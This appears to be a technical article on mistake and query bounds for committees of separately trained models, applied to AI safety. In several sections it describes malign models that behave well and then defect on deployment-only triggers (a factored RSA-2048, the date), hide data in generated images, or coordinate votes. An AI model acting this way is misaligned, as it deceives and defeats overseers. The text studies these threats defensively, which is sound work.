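# Mistake and query bounds relative to the best member of a finite model committee

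## What a model committee is and what counts as a benign member

A model committee is a finite set of k separately trained models that all answer the same questions. A fixed rule either turns their k answers into one action or sends the question to a trusted source instead. Learning theorists have long studied such committees, usually as "prediction with expert advice". For their results to apply, the user needs reason to believe that one member is good but need not know which, and the other members may be wrong in any way. Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) start from the same position in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, where a learner has reason to believe that one algorithm in a known pool will do well but doesn't know which.

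People who train large neural networks cannot certify that a given network will behave acceptably everywhere, but they can train several and hope that at least one does. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir argue in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any particular one. They compare this to replicated servers, which keep a service running when some machines fail, even though nobody knew in advance which ones would.

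### The protocol

In each round, a committee receives an input, such as a payment to approve or a piece of code to review, and each of its k models gives an answer. The committee's rule uses these answers and the record of earlier rounds to decide whether to act on an answer or query. When it queries, the committee abstains and gets the correct answer from the referee, a trusted source that is often a person. A mistake is a round in which the committee acts on a wrong answer. Queries are not mistakes, but they take up the referee's time, and a committee that queries in every round saves the referee no work.

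Settings differ in what the committee learns when it acts without asking. In the classical expert setting, the committee sees the correct answer at the end of every round, as with a weather forecast, so every member's errors can be counted. In other settings, correct answers come only from the referee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a program that imitates a human demonstrator and updates its beliefs only on rounds in which the demonstrator picked the action. In that setting, if all the members agree on a wrong answer, the committee acts on it and does not learn that it was wrong.

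The choice of rule involves a tradeoff between mistakes and queries. In a small example, three models, A, B and C, answer yes or no for four rounds. One rule follows the majority of all three. The unanimity rule answers only if all remaining members agree; otherwise, it makes a query and removes the members that were wrong.

| Round | A | B | C | Correct answer | Majority vote | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
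| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | acts, right | acts, right |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | acts, right | queries, removes C |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | acts, right | acts, right |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | acts, wrong | queries, removes A |

The majority vote makes one mistake and no queries, while the unanimity rule makes no mistakes and two queries. Each query also provides more information than an abstention would, because the referee's answer shows which members were wrong. The scheme of Kalai and colleagues has no referee, and their algorithm returns nothing when it finds too little overlap between the models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), replaces the abstention with one of the previously rejected candidates, so the user always gets a response.

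The best member is the one that makes the fewest errors over the whole run, and m is its number of errors. In the table, the best member is B, with m = 0. In the realizable case, at least one member never errs, so the four rounds above are an example. Nobody can name the best member in advance, because that depends on the errors made over the whole run.

The bounds hold for inputs in any order, even if an opponent who knows all k models picks each input to do the most harm. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Haussler and colleagues (1997) make no assumption about how the sequence is generated, and they measure their algorithm by how many more mistakes it makes than the best expert. This worst-case approach is far too pessimistic for most machine learning, where future inputs usually resemble past ones, but it suits a committee that may contain models that fail deliberately.

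The words "separately trained" also matter, because samples from one model share that model's misconceptions. Developers often put the same question to one model many times and take agreement among the samples as a sign that the answer is right. Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found that 13.4% of the unanimous votes on one medical benchmark were wrong. A rule based only on agreement cannot identify the questions on which the samples share a misconception. Separate training is meant to make shared misconceptions rarer, but the mathematics does not guarantee this, and whether it happens is an empirical question.

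### Benign and malign members

A benign member gives acceptable answers on every input the committee receives, including untested ones. A malign member gives acceptable answers for a while, then gives unacceptable ones on inputs it selects. The symbol b denotes the number of malign members. Many models are neither benign nor malign. For example, a model that is merely poor makes errors from the start, so it can be identified from its record.

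The definition of "malign" depends on a network's behaviour, not its internal workings. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, uses the word similarly for any hypothesis that produces catastrophic output, whether or not it contains anything like a planner. He calls it a "treacherous turn" when a system does well in training but competently pursues unintended ends after deployment. His definition doesn't require deliberate deception.

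A malign member's answers are as acceptable as a benign member's until the moment it departs, so any test made up of earlier rounds scores the two equally. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, argued that a longer test would help in the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Michael Cohen presented his work with Hutter and Nanda. She proposed first running the system in n synthetic environments, each for as long as it will run after deployment. If it comes through all of them, the chance of a failure in deployment should be of order 1/n, so a thousand clean runs would support a risk of roughly one in a thousand. She granted that this would take prohibitive, though not exponential, resources.

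Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", answered that her argument covers random defection but not conditional defection. His example was RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. A model might behave well on every input except one that contains the number's factors. Testers cannot produce that input without factoring the number themselves, so no amount of testing will trigger the defection, but the deployed model may one day receive that input. More ordinary cues would also work as triggers, such as the current year or signs of how closely anyone is checking.

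The 1/n estimate assumes that test environments and deployment come from the same distribution, and a cue that appears only in deployment violates that assumption. Kosoy proposed training on purely synthetic data so that no such cue could exist. Hubinger doubted that anyone could keep such cues from a competitive system, since almost any text from the internet reveals the date. Hubinger's argument seems stronger for a system that reads real text.

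Examining the outputs more closely does not always help either. Kalai and colleagues print three generated pictures of a horse in a meadow that look equally innocent, but one hides a made-up credit card number. Suitable techniques can make such a message provably undetectable from the picture alone. Comparing models reveals it, because the doctored picture is much more probable under the model that generated it than under the others.

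A committee is useful because some departures that no inspection of a single model's output could find show up as disagreement between models. If the guarantee requires at least s of the k models to be safe on a prompt, an attacker who wants to defeat it with a backdoor has to plant the same one in more than k − s of them.

### Best is not the same as benign

The theory compares a committee with its best member, but the user wants the committee to behave like a benign member, which may not be the best one.

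Suppose two models approve payments for a company over 10,000 rounds. The benign model wrongly rejects ten small invoices, which a clerk re-enters the next morning. The malign model is right 9,999 times and then approves a transfer of the company's entire reserves to a stranger's account. The malign model made fewer errors, so it is the best member and m = 1. A theorem that the committee makes few more mistakes than its best member therefore guarantees only that the committee's error count is close to the malign model's.

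In listing possible ways to formalise the problem, Demski notes that a guarantee of very infrequent errors still allows one error at a very important time. A low error rate usually means little damage when errors fall at random, but it is almost no guide to the damage when something selects their timing. He suggests weighting accuracy by importance as one remedy, which assumes that someone can identify the important rounds in advance.

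The gap also affects which members survive. Demski's informal guarantee for the unanimity rule, which he calls the consensus algorithm, requires a member that is non-malign and also either always correct or at least as accurate as every other member. A malign model then cannot control the output, because it can only agree with that member or disagree and block the answer. Without the accuracy condition, this protection can fail. In the payments example, the unanimity rule removes the benign model the first time it wrongly rejects an invoice. If the remaining members are malign, they can then agree on something terrible.

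One fix is to count only unacceptable answers as errors. The benign model's error count then falls to zero, because the ten invoices no longer count against it, and the run becomes an instance of the realizable case. However, the referee must now judge acceptability as well as correctness, and the rule must be able to ignore harmless differences between members, or it will query over every one of them. This may be manageable for a yes-or-no question, but it is much harder for an essay or a long program, because two acceptable answers will rarely be identical.

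Whether a member is benign matters less if it makes no errors during a run. Even a malign model with no errors does no harm during that run, whatever it would do afterwards. But a bound on the committee's own mistakes limits only their number, so the few it permits could still be serious.

### Why anyone studies explicit committees

A Bayesian mixture is the standard way to use many hypotheses at once. It gives each hypothesis in a class a prior weight, updates the weights as data come in, and predicts with the weighted sum. Cohen and colleagues build their imitator this way, using any countable class of policies, for instance all programs of a certain kind, with shorter programs getting more weight. At each step the imitator takes the few policies with the highest current weights, acts to the extent that they agree on the probability of an action, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining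 probability. The only assumption is that the class contains the demonstrator's true policy.

The imitator works well in a toy version. Each candidate policy is a list of twelve numbers, each with three possible values, which makes 531,441 candidates. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator, standing in for an employee of a travel agency, queried about 487 times on average, or 1.5% of the steps, and never lost a client. But this is a tiny class of policies. The number of possible programs doubles with every added bit of length, and a policy worth imitating may need many bits. Cohen and colleagues point out that a time limit on the programs makes the imitator computable, though it would still need far too much computation to be practical. Hubinger remarked in the discussion that with basically any amount of computing power, one would rather use something more efficient, such as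 stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

A committee of k trained networks takes about k times as much compute to run as one network, which is feasible in practice. It keeps the mixture's safety requirement that several serious candidates agree before anything happens. But it covers fewer models, so we have to assume that a good model is among these k, which is a much stronger assumption than that the truth lies somewhere in an enormous class.

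To get k plausible and different candidates, Kosoy proposed training from random starting points, perhaps with noise added to the training, and thought it plausible that the resulting networks would resemble the top few hypotheses of a mixture. Demski describes the same recipe as running the training procedure 100 times with different initialisations and settings. Hubinger doubted that ordinary training would supply the candidates the theory requires. He thought it behaves like a search that stops at the easiest hypothesis to find, and he saw no simple way to get the next best ones. He also pointed to evidence that separate runs tend to resemble each other. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of neural networks may have correlated errors, and said that he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

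Anyone relying on a committee therefore needs three numbers. The first is how many mistakes the committee can make relative to its best member, which grows only with the logarithm of the committee's size, k, if the correct answer is revealed every round. The second is how many queries the committee needs if it may make no mistakes, or if it may make up to a fixed number c, its mistake budget. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents a learning framework that includes the no-mistakes requirement. The third number is k itself, which depends on the benign rate p, the probability that one training run yields a benign model, and on the failure tolerance η, the highest probability the user will accept of all k runs failing to produce one.

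## Mistake bounds: following the weighted majority

The number of mistakes a committee makes relative to its best member depends on how it uses the members' records. A plain majority vote doesn't use them and has no useful bound, because the majority can be wrong in every round while one member never errs (Charikar, 2013, *Learning from Experts*).

Suppose for now that every question has a yes-or-no answer, that the committee must act in every round, and that it learns the correct answer afterwards.

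### Halving

The simplest rule that uses the records is the halving algorithm, which Barzdin and Freivalds studied in the early 1970s. It applies to the realizable case. It predicts with the majority vote of the members that have never been wrong, and after each round it removes every member that erred.

If the committee makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining members gave the wrong answer, so at most half remain after the round. A committee that starts with k members therefore has at most k/2^M left after M mistakes. The member that never errs is always among them, so k/2^M is at least 1, and M is at most log₂ k. Doubling the committee raises this bound by one. A committee of 64 makes at most six mistakes, and a committee of 1,024 at most ten, however long it runs.

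The bound improves if several members are good. If b members are malign and the other k − b never err, at least k − b members always remain, and the same argument gives a bound of log₂(k/(k − b)) mistakes. With 56 malign members out of 64, the committee makes at most three mistakes.

Littlestone and Warmuth show in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that no deterministic rule can improve on the log₂ k mistake bound in general. A deterministic rule always takes the same action given the same answers and records. The proof uses an opponent who controls both the members' answers and the truth. In each round, the opponent has half of the members with perfect records answer yes and the other half answer no, waits for the committee to act, and declares it wrong. Starting from 64 members, the committee makes six mistakes in six rounds, and one member still has a perfect record.

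If every committee member errs at least once, halving eventually removes them all and has no predictions left to follow.

### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth reduce a member's influence when it errs instead of removing it. Every member starts with weight 1. The committee adds up the weight behind "yes" and the weight behind "no" and gives the answer with the larger total. Whenever the committee makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of each member that was wrong by a fixed number β, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Setting β to 0 gives halving again.

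The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at k. When the committee makes a mistake, the members that were wrong hold at least half of W. Multiplying their weights by β removes at least (1 − β)W/2, so the new total is at most (1 + β)/2 times the old one. After M mistakes, the total is at most k((1 + β)/2)^M.

The best member errs m times in the whole run, so its weight never falls below β^m. One member's weight cannot exceed the total, which gives

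β^m ≤ k((1 + β)/2)^M.

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives the bound:

M ≤ (log k + m log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + β)).

With β = 1/2 and logarithms in base 2, the numerator is m + log₂ k and the denominator is log₂(4/3), about 0.415, so the committee makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ k) mistakes. For 64 members, log₂ k is 6. If the best member never errs, the bound is 2.41 × 6, or 14 mistakes, compared with six for halving. The bound is higher by eight because weighted majority does not assume that a perfect member exists. If the best member errs ten times, the bound is 2.41 × 16, or 38 mistakes, and halving has no bound.

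The choice of β depends on how many errors the user expects from the best member. As β approaches 1, the factor on m falls towards 2, but the factor on log k grows without limit. With 64 members, raising β from 1/2 to 0.9 worsens the bound from 38 to 101 when m = 10, but improves it from 2,423 to 2,135 when m = 1,000. A β near 1, which penalises errors mildly, therefore suits long runs in which every member errs fairly often.

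A user who knows a limit on m in advance can do better. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, reduce the problem to halving by means of a trick. They replace each member with a large family of variants, each of which gives the member's answers except in up to m rounds, where it gives the opposite answer. If the best member errs at most m times, one of its variants flips exactly the wrong answers and so never errs. Halving over all the variants then works. The committee does not have to run the variants, because it can count how many of each member's variants are still in play and use that count as the member's weight. These counts are sums of binomial coefficients, which give the method its name, binomial weighting. Its bound is the largest whole number q that satisfies

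q ≤ log₂ k + log₂(the number of ways to choose at most m rounds out of q).

For 64 members and m = 10, this comes to 33 mistakes, five fewer than weighted majority with β = 1/2.

### Why a deterministic rule pays for each error twice

All these bounds allow the committee at least two mistakes for each error of the best member, and no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer. Suppose the committee has two members, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the committee's answer and make the opposite answer correct in every round. After 2m + 1 rounds, the committee has made 2m + 1 mistakes. Exactly one member was wrong in each round, so the better member made at most m mistakes.

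With more members, the opponent first uses the even splits from the halving argument until only two members have made no mistakes, and then has those two disagree every time. Littlestone and Warmuth's lower bound comes from this two-stage strategy. For 64 members and m = 10, the committee makes five mistakes in the first stage and 21 in the second, for a total of 26. The best deterministic rule therefore has a worst case between 26 and 33 mistakes.

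Randomness removes most of the doubling. In the randomized version of weighted majority, the committee picks one member at random in each round, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts on that member's answer. When the weight splits almost evenly, the deterministic rule can be wrong every time, but the randomized rule is wrong only about half the time. The expected number of mistakes is at most

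(m ln(1/β) + ln k) / (1 − β).

Charikar works out that the bound is 1.39m + 2 ln k with β = 1/2 and 1.15m + 4 ln k with β = 3/4. For 64 members and m = 10, β = 1/2 gives a bound of about 22 expected mistakes. The user can bring the factor on m as close to 1 as they like, but this again increases the factor on ln k.

The opponent must not be able to foresee the random choice. The expected bound still holds if the inputs depend on what the committee did in earlier rounds, but the rule is effectively deterministic against an opponent who can predict the next draw. Littlestone and Warmuth also bound the chance of an unlucky run, under the stricter condition that the inputs do not react to the committee's random choices at all. In the example, the chance of more than about 44 mistakes, twice the expected bound, is below one in a thousand. Malign members that watch the committee and adapt to it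 would violate that stricter condition, so only the expected bound is safe to use with them.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, showed that the lowest expected number of mistakes a randomized rule can achieve is m plus a term that equals √(m log k) + log k up to constant factors, for every committee size k and every m. They also showed that this optimum is half the binomial-weighting bound, up to an error of the order of that bound's square root. This error is not always zero. With two members and m = 10, an opponent can force any deterministic rule into 21 mistakes, and their formula for the best randomized rule gives 11.85, somewhat more than half of 21.

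For 64 members, the results compare as follows.

| Rule | Best member never errs | Best member errs 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 6 | no bound |
| Weighted majority, β = 1/2 | 14 | 38 |
| Binomial weighting, m known | 6 | 33 |
| Least that an opponent can force on any deterministic rule | 6 | 26 |
| Randomized weighted majority, β = 1/2 (expected) | 8.3 | 22.2 |
| Best randomized rule, m known (expected) | 3 | between 13 and 19.4 |

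A factor of two can determine whether a committee is worth having. As Filmus and colleagues note, a randomized rule that errs 25% of the time corresponds to a deterministic rule that errs 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

### Why conspiracy does not break the bound

The weighted majority proof uses two facts. The total weight shrinks whenever the committee errs, and the best member's weight cannot fall below β^m. Neither fact depends on how the other k − 1 members behave. The same mistake bound therefore holds even if those members are copies of one another, or if they coordinate every answer based on the rule, the current weights and future inputs.

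Weighted majority does not need its members' errors to be independent, because members that err together all lose weight. The usual argument for averaging or voting, by contrast, relies on the errors being at least partly independent, so that they cancel out.

For example, suppose a committee has 63 malign members and one benign member that never errs, with β = 1/2. The first time the 63 depart together, they outvote the benign member by 63 to 1 and the committee makes a mistake. Each such mistake halves their combined weight, so if they keep departing together, they win the next five votes with weights of 31.5, 15.75, 7.9, 3.9 and 2.0. Their combined weight is then just under 1, and the benign member outvotes them. The malign members have caused six mistakes, well within the limit of 14.

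Halving would have made only one mistake here, since it removes every member that errs. It could make at most six, which would happen if those members erred in successive groups of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and every tie were broken in favor of the wrong answer.

### One mistake can be enough

A halving committee with a benign member can still approve a transfer that empties a company's reserves, as in the earlier payments example. Suppose the same 64 models answer correctly for 5,000 rounds, and in round 5,001 the 63 malign members approve the transfer while the benign member rejects it. The committee follows the majority, then removes all 63 once it learns of its error. It has made only one mistake, which is within the theorem's bound of six even though it emptied the reserves.

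A better way of weighting the members would not have helped, because all 64 had identical records before round 5,001. In that round, 63 members approved and one rejected. The votes would have been the same if the 63 had been benign and the lone dissenter had been a malign model blocking a vital payment. A deterministic rule that has to act must get one of these two cases wrong, and a randomized rule only divides the risk between them. The failure comes from the requirement to act in every round.

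Whether a bound on the number of mistakes is good enough therefore depends on how much harm one mistake can do. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He treats handling catastrophes as a separate problem, which he did not yet know quite how to formulate.

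In his formal version, ρ is the largest difference in expected utility that one decision can make, and latency is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given piece of data. Over T decisions, the goal is to come within the order of ρ × latency × √T of the total utility that an aligned model would achieve. He notes that this goal is meaningful only if ρ × latency is small compared with everything at stake. He also says it resembles the bounds of online learning, the field to which weighted majority belongs.

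The same two quantities determine how useful a committee's mistake bound is. A halving committee of 64 with one perfect member makes at most six mistakes, so if each mistake causes a loss of at most ρ, the total loss is at most 6ρ. A company that uses this committee to approve payments and caps each automatic payment at $1,000 can lose at most $6,000 to wrongly approved payments, even if the other 63 members vote adversarially. Without a cap, a single mistake could lose the company's entire reserves, so a limit of six times that amount offers no protection.

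Latency matters because the proof assumes that each correct answer arrives before the next round. If the company makes 500 payments a day and reviews them only in the evening, the conspirators can depart from the correct answer on all 500 before anyone removes a single member. The company could still bound its mistakes by running 500 separate halving committees with the same members, one for the first payment of each day, one for the second, and so on. Each committee would see its results before its next decision. But each could make up to six mistakes, for a total of 3,000 and a loss of $3 million at the same cap.

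Christiano's low-stakes case also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from the people in charge. A committee needs a similar condition, because a single wrong yes-or-no answer about whether to install a change to its own software could stop the weight updates that all later protection depends on. A user who wants to rely on a mistake bound should keep such questions away from the committee or always send them to a person.

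### The price of seeing few labels

Christiano warns that low-stakes settings can still be dangerous, because things may get worse in thousands of small steps that people do not understand. A committee has the same problem, because its mistake bound holds only if someone reveals the errors. If nobody recognises a mistake, no member loses weight for it, and the members responsible can repeat it any number of times.

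The weighted majority algorithm needs a referee only to report the committee's mistakes, because Littlestone and Warmuth prove the same bound whether the committee adjusts weights in every round or only after its own mistakes. With more than two possible answers, the referee must also supply the right one. If the committee acts on the answer with the most weight and is wrong, the members that gave the right answer held at most half of the total weight, so the same proof applies. If the referee only says "wrong", the committee can penalise just the members behind the answer it acted on, and they may hold only a small share of the weight.

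Often nobody has time to catch every mistake. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, study a forecaster who sees the correct answer, called a label in learning theory, only on request and can make only a limited number of requests. Helmbold and Panizza had proposed this variant of the problem. Such a request differs from a query because the committee has already acted, so it can learn from the label but cannot undo a mistake.

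In the realizable case, suppose the committee uses halving and requests the label after each action with probability ε. Each labelled mistake removes at least half of the remaining members, so at most log₂ k labelled mistakes can occur. Since each mistake is labelled with probability ε, the expected total number of mistakes is at most (log₂ k)/ε. If the company checks one payment in ten, chosen at random, the limit for 64 members rises from six mistakes to an expected 60. The checks must be unpredictable, because otherwise malign members could misbehave only on payments that will go unchecked.

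When even the best member errs, labels become much more valuable. In the method from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the committee again requests each label with probability ε and divides each observed error by ε. If ε is one in ten, each observed error counts ten times, so the members' estimated error totals are correct on average. With q labels over T rounds, the committee makes on the order of T√(ln k/q) more mistakes than the best member. Quadrupling the number of labels halves this excess per round, regardless of the length of the run.

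With 64 members, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 labels, the formula gives an excess of about 645 mistakes, leaving out constant factors, compared with about 204 if the committee sees every label. But the constants matter at this scale. The textbook's guarantee with 99% confidence allows an excess of roughly 7,300 mistakes in those 10,000 rounds, which is close to no guarantee. The textbook also proves that on some sequence of questions, any rule with 1,000 labels makes at least 44 more mistakes in expectation than the best member, even with only two members. The upper and lower bounds match in how the excess scales, but they leave a wide range for its actual size.

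Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, give a method that uses fewer labels when the problem is easy. If one member is strictly better than the others in expectation, the method needs roughly √T labels over T rounds, or about 100 for 10,000 rounds. It still collects enough labels in the worst case. But the saving depends on a steady difference in accuracy, and a malign member that answers perfectly until it departs shows no such difference beforehand.

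The timing of the request also changes the rate. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) covers a learner that can ask for the best action before it acts and gets no feedback in other rounds. If it can ask often enough, its excess is of order T² ln k/q², so doubling the number of requests divides the excess by four. In the example, again without constants, going from 1,000 to 2,000 requests lowers the figure from about 416 to 104. The same increase in labels that arrive after the action lowers it only from 645 to 456. A request made in advance also prevents any mistake in its own round.

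## Query bounds: answering only when members agree

In the realizable case, a committee that may query the referee before it acts can avoid all mistakes. The referee's workload then depends on how often a committee of k members must query.

### The unanimity rule

Li and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the inputs. In each round the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only after it says "I don't know". A single wrong answer fails the whole run, so the learner has to recognise every input on which it might be wrong. This is why they call the framework "knows what it knows".

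For a finite committee, the unanimity rule achieves this with at most k − 1 queries. The rule removes only members that gave a wrong answer, so a perfect member, one that never errs, always remains. When all the remaining members agree, their answer matches the perfect member's and is therefore right. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the rule removes it after the query. The committee starts with k members and always keeps at least one, so it can query at most k − 1 times.

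The committee of A, B and C in the first section's table reached this limit, with two queries for three members. A committee of 64 makes at most 63 queries, and a committee of 1,024 at most 1,023. The argument works for any number of possible answers, not just yes and no.

The rule also needs no feedback on the rounds in which it answers, because a unanimous answer is always right. Weighted majority, by contrast, needs someone to notice its mistakes. A malign member cannot cause a query on its own without giving a wrong answer, and any member whose wrong answer leads to a query is removed. If only b members ever err, the committee therefore makes at most b queries.

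In the earlier example of 63 malign models and one benign model, halving approves the transfer of the company's reserves. Under the unanimity rule, the benign model's rejection triggers a query, a person refuses the transfer, and the rule removes all 63 malign models at once.

Li and colleagues extend the rule to members that may abstain by outputting "I don't know". The committee queries whenever a member abstains or two members disagree. The number of queries is at most k − 1 plus the total number of times the members abstain. If each of 64 members abstains at most five times, the bound is 63 + 320 = 383 queries.

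### Why one dissenter is enough to force a query

The bound of k − 1 queries is linear in k, so doubling the committee roughly doubles the number of queries that the unanimity rule may need. The mistake bound for halving is logarithmic, so the same doubling adds only one mistake. The bounds differ because a wrong majority vote removes at least half of the remaining members, while a query is guaranteed to remove only one.

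No rule that must avoid all mistakes can do better in the worst case. Suppose all k members have perfect records, and in the first round member 1 answers "yes" while everyone else answers "no". Whichever answer the committee acts on, the opponent can declare the other correct, because the perfect member could be among those who gave it. The committee therefore has to query. The referee answers "no", member 1 leaves, and in the next round member 2 dissents alone. This can go on for k − 1 rounds, forcing a query each time. In each round, the dissenter might be a malign member blocking a vital payment or the only benign member refusing a theft.

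Randomness hardly helps here, although it removed most of the doubling in the mistake bounds. Suppose the user accepts a 1% chance that the committee makes any mistake during the run. In each of these rounds, the committee can act on the majority's answer with at most 1% probability, since the dissenter may be right, and on the dissenter's answer with at most 1% probability, since the majority may be right. It must therefore query with at least 98% probability in each of them.

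*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that the worst case occurs if, for every group of two or more members, there is an input on which exactly one member dissents. Ordinary committees can satisfy this condition. For example, a committee might have 1,024 models that approve payments up to limits of $1, $2 and so on up to $1,024, with the $1,024 model being right. Only the $1 model rejects a payment of $2, and the query removes it. Of the remaining models, only the $2 model rejects a payment of $3. An opponent who keeps raising the payment by a dollar forces 1,023 queries.

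For some families of hypotheses, the number of queries can be far larger than the number of mistakes. Li and colleagues mention rules of the form "say yes if all of these conditions hold", built from n yes-or-no features. A learner that guesses "no" when in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never make a mistake can need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million queries.

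Paul Christiano raised the same difficulty for malign hypotheses in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He imagined N hypotheses about a human, one correct and the rest bad, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the bad hypotheses propose the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one bad hypothesis predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and the rest agree with the correct one. Every decision splits the hypotheses N − 1 to 1, and the outlier is right on only one of them. Christiano saw no option but to ask the human every time.

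Michael Cohen replied that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because earlier queries will have ruled out some of the bad hypotheses. If the catastrophic decision comes last, each bad hypothesis has already disagreed once and been ruled out, so N − 1 queries are enough rather than N, which matches the bound for the unanimity rule.

Christiano was concerned about Bayesian mixtures, in which the number of queries would grow as one over the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. He thought that weight was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of queries absurd. In a committee of k equally weighted models, the corresponding weight is 1/k. A user with the resources to train and run 1,024 models can probably handle 1,023 queries too, especially since the limit does not grow with the length of the run. Over a million payments, the referee would see at most about one in a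 thousand. The queries may all arrive in the first week, but the linear bound is still a much smaller problem for explicit committees than for the mixtures they replace.

### When queries fall to log k

If every disagreement splits the remaining members into two large parts, each query removes many of them whichever side is right. With even splits, a committee of k members makes at most log₂ k queries, which is 10 for 1,024 members. If the splits are uneven but each query still removes at least a tenth of the remaining members, the committee makes at most ln k / ln(1/0.9) queries, or 65 for 1,024 members.

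A user who can choose the inputs may be able to produce such splits. In the committee of payment limits, a test payment of $513 divides the 1,024 models in half, and ten well-chosen payments find the right one. The opponent forced 1,023 queries on the same committee only by controlling the order of the payments. Active learning is the study of how to choose which inputs to query. According to *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023), Dasgupta showed in 2004 that a greedy method, which always queries the input that splits the most hypotheses, is close to optimal. If any method can identify the true hypothesis in q queries, the greedy one needs at most on the order of q log k.

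But this helps only if some inputs split the committee and the user can find them. Suppose each member outputs yes on one input unique to it and no on everything else. Each input then separates at most one member from the rest, so the best possible q is k − 1. Malign members that deviate only on a cue testers cannot produce are worse, because no test input makes them disagree.

Cohen thought Christiano's example was a poor guide to how disagreements usually arise. He argued that if a learner first observes a paragraph of text, half or more of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth will have predicted something else, not just one. As long as this continues, the number of queries grows only logarithmically. Christiano accepted that this would hold "for a while", but he thought the logarithmic phase must end if there are any treacherous hypotheses, since competent ones will hardly ever err by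 accident.

For a committee of trained networks, most of that phase is probably over before the first round, because training has already ruled out models that get ordinary inputs wrong. The remaining disagreements are more likely to be the uncommon ones that separate a few members from the rest.

The committee can also make fewer queries when several members are perfect and the user knows there are at least g of them. Perfect members always give the same answer, so a minority smaller than g cannot include any of them, and the committee can safely overrule it. If the minority has g or more members, the committee queries and removes the members that were wrong. This removes at least g members, none of them perfect. The committee therefore makes no mistakes and at most (k − g)/g queries.

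With 64 members of which at least eight are perfect, this limit is seven queries, whereas the unanimity rule could need 56. A committee of 6,400 with 800 perfect members would have the same limit, because only the share of perfect members matters. When g = 1, the limit is k − 1 again. Overestimating g is risky, because if the user believes that eight of the 64 are perfect but only six are, the committee may overrule all six.

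### Spending a mistake budget

If each of the k committee members says yes to only one input, a different one for each member, then a learner that must avoid all mistakes may need k − 1 queries to find the perfect member. A learner allowed one mistake needs no queries. It answers no until it is wrong, and the perfect member is the one that said yes to that input.

Sayedi and colleagues generalise this to allow up to c mistakes. With 1,024 members and c = 1, the committee follows the majority when fewer than 32 members dissent and queries when 32 or more do. Until it makes a mistake, each query removes at least 32 members, whichever side was wrong, so it makes at most 32 queries. If it makes a mistake, only the dissenters remain, and there are fewer than 32 of them. The committee then switches to the unanimity rule, which needs fewer than 32 further queries, so the total is below 64.

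The number 32 is the square root of 1,024. For a general budget, the threshold is s = k^(c/(c+1)): the committee follows the majority when the minority has fewer than s members and queries otherwise. Before the first mistake, every query removes at least s members, which allows at most

k/s = k^(1/(c+1))

queries. The first mistake leaves fewer than s members and a budget of c − 1. The committee then recalculates the threshold for the members it has left and continues in the same way. If the bound already holds for a budget of c − 1, this second stage adds at most

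c · s^(1/c) = c · k^(1/(c+1))

queries. Together the two stages give at most (c + 1) · k^(1/(c+1)) queries, and the unanimity rule provides the starting case, c = 0.

The committee must query when the minority is exactly as large as the threshold. Sayedi and colleagues' printed algorithm follows the majority in that case, as does the version in Balsubramani's 2015 survey, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*. Once the budget is used up, the threshold is 1, so a committee following the printed version would go with the majority even when one member disagrees, and could make one more mistake than the budget allows. The explanation in Sayedi and colleagues' text uses the correct comparison.

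They also connect the problem to the puzzle of dropping eggs from a building to find the highest floor from which an egg survives. Someone with one egg must try the floors one by one. Someone with two can skip many floors at a time with the first egg, and about √(2n) drops are enough for n floors. A committee with a budget of c mistakes corresponds to someone with c + 1 eggs. The comparison suggests lowering the threshold as members leave, which reduces the bound for c = 1 from 2√k to √(2k).

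Balsubramani suspected that the analysis could be tightened for larger budgets as well. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, proved a sharper bound, which counts queries and mistakes together. Their total is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, c + 1) ≤ k,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of t. For c = 0 the condition is 1 + t ≤ k, so t is k − 1, as before. For 1,024 members, the two bounds compare as follows.

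| Mistake budget c | Smallest minority that triggers a query at the start | Most queries, Sayedi and colleagues | Most queries and mistakes together, Zhang and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 32 | 64 | 44 |
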